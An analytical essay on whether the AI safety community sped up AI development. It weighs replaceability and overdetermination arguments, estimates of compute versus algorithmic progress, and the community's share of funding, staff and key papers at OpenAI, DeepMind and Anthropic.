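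Schindler is a poor model for most researchers at frontier labs. He did less for the war effort than his replacement would have, whereas AI companies try to hire whoever will make the most progress. The careers service 80,000 Hours once used replaceability to partly defend harmful jobs, but apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It pointed out that the person hired is usually the best candidate and that some jobs would otherwise stay empty. Even if a replacement would have done half the harm, the harm that would not otherwise have happened may still be large.

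Other objections concern how employers hire. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, notes that many firms hire everyone who is good enough, so one more recruit displaces nobody. If a recruit does displace someone, that person goes elsewhere and may displace someone else in turn. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". A safety-minded engineer who joins one AI company may therefore free the runner-up to join another, in which case the industry gains a worker even if the first company does not.

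### When the replacement would have come later

People are arguing about the timing of AI, whereas it hardly matters whether a bottle breaks now or a moment later. AGI's eventual arrival may be overdetermined, but its arrival in January 2031 is not. In the earlier example with a slower rival, the faster laboratory can fairly say that it isn't to blame for the 8 months of acceleration that would have happened anyway, but it is still responsible for the other 4.

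Speeding up AI may be inexcusable even if AI arrives only slightly sooner as a result. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting someone who is about to be shot by a hitman, which is wrong under most moral theories that look beyond consequences. Parfit's view is more lenient, because he asks whether the victim is worse off overall. On his view, how bad it is to speed up AI by four months depends on how much safer people could have made it in that time.

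### How AI researchers use the excuse

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, gave the clearest version of this excuse. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Critics said this work sped up AI by making it more useful. Christiano replied that other methods worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more important "it also becomes increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes this passage and argues against it.

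The essay first argues that what was obvious to Christiano may not have been obvious to others. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and there was little commercial pressure before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay's example is chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning), which a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it became widely known. This is a good reason to demand evidence that a rival was close, though it doesn't show how long others would have taken to develop RLHF.

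The essay also argues that small early gains grow into large ones, because progress builds on itself. A critic in the discussion showed that this doesn't follow if progress is exponential. If AI's capability doubles every 12 months and a discovery raises it by 10%, every later milestone arrives about seven weeks sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late. If someone else would have made the same discovery before AGI arrived, AGI may not arrive any sooner, because capability would have reached the same level by then anyway.

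The gain lasts only if something else changes in the meantime. Glover calls such effects spirals, as when votes for a small party persuade more people that it can win. A defender of the essay argued similarly that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, growth of 20% a year would turn it into about $12 billion after ten years. The critic asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount whenever it came. Early success may well attract money and staff who stay, but that depends on how investors behave, and exponential growth alone does not establish it.

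The essay's best argument is that if every safety researcher used this excuse, their small accelerations would add up. Glover gives the example of 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager notices what any one bandit took, but all the villagers lose their lunch. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm rather than none. The same reasoning applies if a hundred researchers each bring AGI forward by two days. It doesn't apply in the same way if each researcher's effect is truly zero, although the group could still have a large effect.

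The essay concludes that people should advance AI only if the case for doing so is "overwhelming", since money and prestige make them too ready to believe such arguments. The critic replied that many safety researchers feel the opposite social pressure. The critic also pointed out that Christiano's argument shows only that the damage is small. It cannot by itself justify work with no safety benefit.

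### What intention and foresight change

Parfit later gave up his appeal to groups. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft that explains blame by what each person had reason to believe. If neither assassin knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, so both are guilty of attempted murder. If they agreed to shoot together, each made the other's shot more likely before the death was overdetermined. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view, and argues that intentions affect both whether such acts are permissible and who is liable for them.

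Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they could have expected to have before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish the same dangerous result on the same day, and a 20% chance that nobody else ever will. The researcher's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the rival publishes and 1 if nobody else does, so the degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, though the expected effect of publishing is only 20% of the harm. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally.

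People can rarely be sure what their rivals will do, and Parfit thought that this often defeated the excuse. If holding back has no downside, and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too, each person should do so. But a safety-minded founder may believe that holding back alone would leave the field to less careful companies and make the outcome worse. The founder is then claiming that the company made AI safer than its replacement would have, not that it made no difference, and needs evidence for that claim.

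## How much of deep learning's progress would have happened anyway?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. It needs fast chips, a lot of data, and methods that make good use of both. People who think today's AI was coming anyway point out that most of these came from people with other aims, many of whom had never heard of the AI safety community.

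### Chips that other customers paid for

When Jensen Huang co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia in 1993, video games were the natural market for its graphics processing units (GPUs), according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia played its way to the domination of AI* (2023). A GPU draws a scene by doing thousands of simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists largely of similar calculations. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its GPUs for more than graphics. Scientists ran climate models and financial calculations on them, and by 2009 teams at Stanford and New York University were using them to train neural networks, according to SIGGRAPH's *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025). In 2012 Hinton and his two students trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that led to the auction for their services, on two Nvidia cards originally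 built for gaming, according to SIGGRAPH's *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*.

Business Insider's *The weird way video games are paving the road to the future* quotes the programmer Jeff Atwood, who wrote in March 2016 that all the big advances in computing speed since 2007 had come from gaming cards. Nvidia's GPU business took in $5.82 billion in fiscal 2017. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* credits the year's record profit margins partly to gaming and partly to newer markets that already included AI.

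Data accumulated in a similar way. People wrote web pages and forum posts for each other, and AI researchers later collected them. The field also had plenty of researchers. In 1989, LeCun, the critic of extinction fears, published a network that could read handwritten digits.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, found that GPU computing speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. A company that started later could therefore do the same training for less money.

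The argument from gaming is much weaker for recent years. Spending on the 24 AI chips in Epoch AI's data rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year over that period, compared with roughly 33% in the longer series, though the two figures use different measures of performance. If AI companies' money paid for some of that improvement, the recent hardware trend is partly a result of the AI boom and can't show that the boom would have happened anyway.

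### Dividing progress between scale and methods

Researchers have tried to measure how much of deep learning's progress came from training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and how much came from algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same performance with less compute). If most of the progress came from compute, and gamers' purchases had funded the chips that provided it, individual AI laboratories might seem unimportant.

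Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues then fitted a formula, which in simplified form is:

L = A / (N × e^(a×t))^α + B / (D × e^(b×t))^β

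L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of text it trained on, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants estimated from the data, apart from e, which is about 2.718. The terms containing t make each parameter and each word of text more useful over time. If a newer model predicts better than expected for its size and data, the difference counts as an improvement in methods.

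Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the constants also show how fast efficiency improved. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months in the conference version.

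They then used Shapley values to divide the gains among inputs instead of companies. They used the formula to predict how well an old model would have performed with a newer model's size, data or methods. They found that 60–95% of the gains came from scale, meaning larger models and more data, depending on which two models they compared. In the examples below, an LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, compares all the words in a passage with each other at once.

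| Change | Share from scale | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple 2012 network to 2016 LSTM | 59% | 41% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 transformer | 79% | 21% |
| Simple 2012 network to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The division is different in other fields. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied a similar analysis to image recognition and attributed 25–70% of the gains to better methods. Methods accounted for most of the improvement from AlexNet to one later network, after which most of the improvement in that network's successors came from scale and data.

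### Many small improvements and two large ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablation experiments to measure the effect of particular methods. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. A newer way of representing word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer version of the function that each artificial neuron applies made it 1.17 times as efficient. Together, all the innovations they tested made less than a tenfold difference, whereas the trend found by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold improvement over about a decade.

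Even the small figures may be too high when multiplied together. Based on the product of separate test results, putting four older components back into a transformer should have made it 3.43 times less efficient, but it became only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

They found much of the missing improvement by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and they extrapolated that it was 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² calculations, their figure for a 2023 training budget, though the largest models of the time used far more. A further 3.7-fold gain came from "Chinchilla rebalancing", which means training smaller networks on more text. DeepMind found in 2022 that developers had been making their networks too large for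 the amount of training text, and that rebalancing the two would give better results for the same compute.

These two changes produced 88% of the efficiency gains at that 2023 compute budget and 91% at 2 × 10²³ calculations, which Gundlach and colleagues took as the 2025 frontier. The percentages are measured on a logarithmic scale because efficiency gains multiply, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain.

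This result is consistent with the 60–95% share for scale, because Gundlach and colleagues divided only the progress that came from efficiency. But it weakens the argument that progress was inevitable because it came from thousands of small improvements, so removing any one team would hardly have mattered. If most of the efficiency gain came from a single design, it matters a great deal how soon someone else would have found that design or one as good.

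### Do the figures really measure better methods?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of the method. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025, the transformer's advantage could still have grown tenfold with size. The method used by Ho and colleagues would then record a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, though nobody had improved them. The essay guesses that changes to the core learning methods since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of ten. The author admits to having no experience training language models.

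The essay checks this guess against the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat reaches similar performance for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The guess is therefore possible, but other combinations of factors would fit the total equally well.

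Anson Ho accepted much of this criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Published estimates of yearly improvement, including their margins of error, ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and Ho's own formula had wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho's best guess was still about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a rate well above earlier estimates when it included only the models with the best methods at each date.

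Ho also thought that better data explained much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, whose training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. AI companies pay for the better data, so its existence depends on their decisions, whereas people wrote the web pages for their own reasons.

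Ho also had doubts about the rival explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ calculations and extrapolated the results to 10²³, a millionfold increase. The transformer's advantage might not keep growing at the same rate over that range.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that these estimates may be biased because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If good methods encourage laboratories to scale up, the formula will credit scale with some of the gains that came from methods. If good methods make scaling up seem less necessary, the formula will credit methods with some of the gains that came from scale. In Whitfill's simulations, methods that improved by 45% a year could appear to improve by 16.5% in the first case or 93% in the second.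 A comparison with controlled experiments suggested that the true rate of algorithmic progress might be nine times lower than Ho and colleagues had estimated, though Whitfill called this a first pass.

### Who decided to buy the compute?

Even a perfect division between scale and methods wouldn't show that progress was inevitable, because someone has to decide to pay for scale. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips and ran them for 1.53 times as long, while the chips became 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth.

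If developers had used the same number of chips for the same length of time each year, compute would have grown about eightfold in six years, instead of more than 5,000-fold. At that pace, reaching the same level would have taken about 25 years. Nobody expects that spending would have stayed flat for so long, but the calculation shows how much of the growth depended on willingness to spend.

That willingness depended on what they believed. Epoch AI suggests that compute grew quickly at first because developers "realized that deep learning methods could be scaled with good results", though it isn't confident in this explanation. People who think the decision to scale could have gone differently argue that a few researchers and investors bet on size before the evidence was strong. Had they bet on something else, the chips would still have existed, but might have been used for games and weather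 forecasting for several more years.

Better methods would probably have arrived later too. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look modest in small experiments but be valuable at large scale, so researchers may not discover its value until someone has bought a lot of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) similarly assumes, in its model of future progress, that spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. If so, some of the progress credited to methods also depends on the people who chose to spend on compute.

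The best evidence that the companies were interchangeable comes from a later period. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, allowing for compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. Methods particular to one company explained 14–18% of the differences across models, and mattered most for smaller models.

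This suggests that if one leading company had disappeared in 2023, another with as many chips could have built something similar. But by then the main companies were all investing heavily in large language models. Comparing them can't show whether they would have scaled without an example to follow, the most obvious being GPT-3.

### Discoveries made more than once

If several groups reached an idea separately, that suggests it was coming anyway and that removing one group would have caused little delay. Teams at Stanford, New York University and Toronto all trained neural networks on GPUs within a few years of each other, so this step probably didn't depend on any one of them.

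The belief in scaling passes the same test, with a qualification. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* that errors in language, image and speech tasks fell in a regular pattern as the amount of training data grew. Gundlach and colleagues note that the pattern had the same steepness for two kinds of network and two training procedures. OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws for language models just over two years later, in January 2020. The groups weren't completely separate, because Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, had previously worked at Baidu.

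The Baidu paper is good evidence that without OpenAI, someone would still have discovered that scaling was predictable, but weaker evidence that someone would have acted on the discovery as soon. Baidu had the result first, as well as money and engineers, and any other company could have read the paper, but OpenAI was the company that trained GPT-3.

The Chinchilla correction fits the overdetermination view better. OpenAI's 2020 advice on how to balance a network's size against its data was wrong, and DeepMind corrected it two years later. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and finding it required a series of expensive runs, so researchers corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter. The essay cites this as support for a view it loosely associates with Christiano, that people working on a machine learning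 problem quickly get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. On that view, small discoveries follow once the spending starts, regardless of who is doing the research. The essay makes an exception for new paradigms, and the transformer may have been one.

Multiple discovery is also hard to count fairly. Once Google had published the transformer, nobody else had a reason to invent it, so the lack of a second inventor doesn't show that Google was irreplaceable. The same is true of any idea that spreads quickly.

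### The fact, the date and the path

Deep learning would probably have become powerful eventually even if some of its contributors had never worked on it. Its chips, data and basic methods came from many separate sources, and it is hard to see why companies with so much to gain would have ignored it for decades. This counts against Torres if "no race" means that companies would never have competed to build powerful AI.

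The date was much less certain. Suppose every developer had started scaling two years later and then increased spending on the same schedule. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same spending would have bought about 1.7 times as much compute. Compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, so the cheaper chips would have made up only about five months of the two-year delay. Developers could have made up more by increasing spending faster or by using better methods developed in the meantime. They would have made up less if chips had improved more slowly because AI companies were buying fewer of them.

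The path was probably the least certain of the three. If nobody had found the transformer or anything as good, replacing the 352-fold advantage estimated by Gundlach and colleagues would have taken about four years of growth in compute. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold, which would have taken less than a year and a half to replace. Someone might well have found a substitute sooner, but it could have had different strengths and come from a different company. Even if large language models had arrived at about the same time, we can't tell from measurements of compute and efficiency which companies would have led, how much they would have published, or whether they would have employed people worried about catastrophe.

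## What share of the money, people and ideas came from the safety community?

Records of who funded the early AGI companies, who worked for them and who wrote the important papers give some idea of how much the safety community contributed. But its share depends heavily on the total each contribution is measured against. A grant can be a large part of a young laboratory's funds but a negligible part of what the industry spends today.

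### Money for three young companies

*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023) lists the money that AGI companies received from people linked to the safety community. Tallinn and Musk gave seed money to DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $30 million to OpenAI. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, invested in Anthropic.

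Tallinn's stake in DeepMind was only about 1%. The safety community's share is larger if Musk counts as a member, and larger still if Thiel does. Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute when he became DeepMind's first major backer. His later remarks about the Antichrist make him an odd member of the community, but his money reached Hassabis through it.

OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion by the time Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017, a sum equal to 3% of the pledges. The grant's share of the money OpenAI had actually received could have been larger, because the pledges may not have been paid in full. If the other funders had paid only a tenth of what they promised, the grant would have been 23% of the money received.

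Anthropic relied on the community most. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in its first round, and FTX put in about $500 million roughly a year later. In spring 2023 Anthropic told potential investors it would need to spend $1 billion over the next 18 months to build its next leading model, twice what FTX had invested. FTX's shares carried no votes, so they gave Bankman-Fried no formal say in how the company was run. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the private-share marketplace Augment, puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company when FTX's bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024.

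### The same money beside later spending

Much larger investors soon followed. Amazon put about $8 billion into Anthropic in instalments from 2023, 16 times FTX's $500 million (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. FTX's investment is about 0.35% of that total.

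FTX's share is larger when measured against the money Anthropic had used up rather than the full $141 billion. Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned, and FTX's investment was equal to 5% of that. The 5% figure is a better guide to how much FTX helped Anthropic get where it is, since most of the $141 billion had not yet bought anything.

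The sums look tiny next to the whole industry's spending. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At their combined rate of up to $740 billion a year, the four companies would spend Open Philanthropy's $30 million in about 21 minutes and FTX's $500 million in about six hours.

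| Contribution | Compared with a budget of the time | Compared with $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, $30 million | 3% of the $1 billion pledged | 0.004% |
| FTX to Anthropic, about $500 million | 50% of the $1 billion Anthropic planned to spend over 18 months | 0.07% |

Both shares fall by a factor of 740. Planned spending is larger still. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) adds up what those four companies and Oracle have promised to spend on data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. Some of that spending has nothing to do with AI, but even if half were excluded, FTX's investment would equal only 0.03% of the rest.

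This comparison is good evidence that the community's money has little effect on the pace of AI now, but not that this was true in the past, because nobody was offering OpenAI hundreds of billions of dollars in 2017.

### Would the money have come from someone else?

Early money can matter more than late money because a company that closes early can't raise more. But an early investment makes a large difference only if nobody else would have made it. Mallaby thinks nobody else would have backed DeepMind in 2010. Tallinn thinks Anthropic was in a much stronger position in 2021. He has said that its founders, like other groups leaving OpenAI, would have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

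Tallinn knows the deal first-hand, but he also has an interest in believing that his investment did no harm. His comparison with other groups is weaker than it looks, because Safe Superintelligence, one of the best-known companies started by people leaving OpenAI, was founded in 2024, after ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund anyone with the right experience. Still, Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3, so they would very likely have found some money.

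The discussion under *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* covers the same question for OpenAI. An anonymous commenter had looked through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, who arranged the grant for Open Philanthropy. The commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought it more likely that the original funders would have given more, or that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. If the commenter is right about the fundraising, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's turn towards business.

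A critic replied that cutting-edge research is too unpredictable for this. The critic compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. A $30 million grant buys 30 draws, which give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success. If the laboratory can already afford 100 draws, the grant raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it can afford 1,000, success is nearly certain without the grant. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much of the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI could actually have used.

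The first commenter, who had sat on the board of another AI research company, thought the urn was a bad analogy. Investors in that company had responded to a good story and a series of smaller results, so the commenter argued that OpenAI would not have needed a spectacular model to raise another $30 million. The commenter is probably right that OpenAI would have survived, but with less money it might have tried fewer expensive experiments.

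### A seat on the board and a seal of approval

Karnofsky has explained that part of the purpose of Open Philanthropy's funding was a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, so that his organisation could help govern OpenAI at an important stage. Adding to OpenAI's funds was not the main aim. Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal. He thought this was approval, since a funder known for worrying about AI was publicly treating OpenAI as a safety project.

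Open Philanthropy, a leading safety funder, granted OpenAI $30 million. That was 3% of the pledges to OpenAI but, by Hoffman's count, more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Someone deciding where to work could reasonably have taken the grant's size as a strong recommendation of OpenAI.

The anonymous commenter remembered the deal as less calculated. By this account, start-ups normally offer board seats to major early backers, and Altman thought Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but didn't mind if it declined. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI offered the seat in exchange for approval, though the grant could have lent approval even if Altman didn't intend it to.

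Some potential investors in Anthropic also worried that investing would signal approval. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid endorsing the company's plans and partly because he feared that owning shares would bias his judgement. Tallinn also hesitated to endorse the plans, but he accepts that having investors who shared the founders' aims may have helped early recruitment. If these investors' approval attracted researchers who would otherwise have stayed away, part of the money's effect should be counted under people.

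### How many people, and doing what?

The EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki, counts about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety. Its page *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the world spends between $700 million and $1.25 billion a year on AI safety and more than $100 billion on making AI more capable. It gives a ratio of roughly 100 or 150 to 1, though its higher safety figure implies 80 to 1. Dividing the $740 billion of planned capital spending by the same safety figures gives a ratio between about 590 to 1 and 1,060 to 1, but this overstates the gap because the capital spending also includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

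A matching headcount for capabilities depends on whether it includes chip designers, data-centre engineers and people who build products on top of existing models. The 1,100 safety staff would be about 10% of the combined workforce if there were 10,000 capabilities staff, and about 1% if there were 100,000.

The community's part in the speed-up depends on the people who worried about catastrophe and also made AI more capable. Neither percentage counts only those people, and most of the 1,100 are presumably doing something else. Some jobs are also hard to classify. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. A better character may make a model safer and also attract more customers.

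Anthropic is so large that any headcount depends heavily on how its staff are classified. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, repeats Habryka's claim that most of the effective altruist talent in AI safety is now at Anthropic. Ngo hasn't tried to check the claim but thinks it isn't far off. The safety community looks small and harmless if everyone at Anthropic with a safety title counts as safety staff, but its contribution to capabilities looks far larger if everyone there who shares the community's fears counts towards capabilities.

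MATS, which trains people for AI safety research, is one of the few programmes with data on what its trainees do next. In one survey of its alumni, 49% were working on alignment or on control (methods for preventing harm from AI systems that may not be trustworthy), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is about 35 people in safety for every one in capabilities. More recent career data give a ratio of about 8 to 1. People may have changed jobs since the survey, or the two counts may use different definitions of capabilities work.

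Even a ratio of 8 to 1 sounds reassuring, and a member of the MATS team thinks the programme would be worthwhile at a much worse one. They estimate that one typical new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they say a figure of 10 would not be crazy. *Agrippa's Shortform* reports a more cautious view from Ngo, that one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers seemed worth it. The career data can't confirm these judgements about how much good each kind of researcher does.

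A defender of such programmes illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the trainees went into capabilities. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio can improve even when programmes speed up capabilities work a lot. If they added 5,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio would still improve, to 7.5:1, while the capabilities workforce grew by half. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how much less time the safety researchers would have.

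MATS offers little evidence about how the companies were founded. It began after Anthropic did, and its alumni entered an industry that already had plenty of money and staff.

### Who wrote the important papers?

Four ideas that shaped today's language models were the transformer, scaling laws, the Chinchilla correction and RLHF. Their authors are known and can be counted, but each author's motives are harder to know.

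| Work | Authors | Links to the safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Eight researchers at Google | No evident safety motive |
| RLHF, 2017 | Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | At least five, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg |
| Scaling laws for language models, 2020 | Ten researchers at OpenAI | Four went on to found Anthropic |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Thirty-one researchers at OpenAI | Six went on to help found Anthropic |
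| Chinchilla, 2022 | A team at DeepMind | Few personal links, apart from those of the company's founders |

The safety community had no obvious part in the transformer, the most valuable of these inventions. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it mainly to improve machine translation. The community's share was largest in RLHF, which its inventors presented as a way to give AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down. The 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" extended earlier work that had trained simpler systems from human judgements.

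Scaling laws, with four of ten authors (40%), and GPT-3, with six of 31 (about 19%), fall in between. Later employment is only a rough sign of earlier motives, and people who stayed at OpenAI may have worried about catastrophe too. Ilya Sutskever, who officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's transformers, later helped lead a team on controlling superhuman AI and then founded Safe Superintelligence. Historians will count him as part of the safety community if they judge him by his later career, but may not if they look for a stated safety motive in 2019.

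Giving every author an equal share also hides who made the decisions. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. At the time, most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot, and some of his colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei hoped getting far ahead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them. He had also wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so he could apply RLHF to it.

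Amodei's colleagues agreed to the plan for their own reasons. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his belief in large transformers, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. Alec Radford had already shown with the first GPT that the approach was promising, and he made no public commitment to safety of the kind Altman did. If the project needed both Amodei's insistence and his colleagues' support, losing either would have stopped or delayed it. The safety community was responsible for a large part of GPT-3, but the rest of OpenAI contributed more than money.

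The Chinchilla correction shows how a person can carry an idea from one company to another. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo arguing for larger language models. Others at DeepMind later worked out how to build them more efficiently. One of them, Arthur Mensch, later co-founded the French AI company Mistral, which has never been close to the safety community. Attributing Chinchilla to Irving's memo would go too far, but a list of authors leaves out this sort of influence.

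The safety community's share of the authors on OpenAI's scaling laws paper also doesn't measure its share of the discovery, because a team at Baidu had already found a similar pattern.

### A small share of researchers, but a large share of those aiming at AGI

Most machine learning researchers in the 2010s were not trying to build AGI. If the few who were trying had much more influence on when it would arrive, the safety community could have mattered a great deal despite being a tiny part of the field. Two people from the community argued about this in July 2026.

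The more optimistic of them said that safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing AI's capabilities but a much larger share of those making it safe. Safety researchers' work should therefore usually do more for safety than for capabilities, provided there is a plausible way for it to help. The critic replied that this might have been reasonable to think before OpenAI existed, or even before Anthropic did, but that the two companies had since produced a huge part of the progress in capabilities, and safety researchers were closely involved with both.

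The optimist accepted the history but did not expect it to repeat itself. In the past, most researchers didn't take AGI seriously. The safety community did only a modest share of all capabilities work but a much larger share of the work by people who believed in AGI, and so it helped create the companies. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, had predicted in 2021 that safety researchers would cause considerable acceleration, and the optimist thought she had been right. By 2026, belief in AGI was common in the leading laboratories. The optimist therefore thought that one more person persuaded by a friend to work on safety would speed up AI much less than before, but was open to evidence against this.

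The critic answered that believing in AGI was the wrong test. Some people talk about AGI because it has become respectable. Others try to work out for themselves what advanced AI will be like, and they speed up its development by describing what to build next and, in many cases, building it. The critic thought that most researchers, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, still didn't take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself or far surpass people. More people at Anthropic did, which the critic thought had helped the company catch up from far behind. The critic added that Barnes was now making a similar mistake about METR by underestimating how much its work speeds up AI. The critic also thought that helping to start the companies should count as capabilities work. If it does, the community did a very significant part of the past decade's capabilities work.

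Some invented numbers show what the two disagree about. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 are aiming at AGI, and 30 of those 100 come from the safety community. The community is then 0.3% of the field but 30% of those aiming at AGI. If each of the 100 does as much to bring AGI forward as any other researcher, the community's share of the work is 0.3%. If each does ten times as much, the share is about 3%, and if each does 100 times as much, it is about 15%.

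Now suppose that 5,000 researchers are aiming at AGI and 300 of them come from the safety community. The community has ten times as many people in this group as before, but its share has fallen to 6%. The optimist argues that its share has fallen in this way today. The critic would reply that most of the 5,000 are working on AGI because it is fashionable, so the group that matters is still small and the community's share of it is still high.

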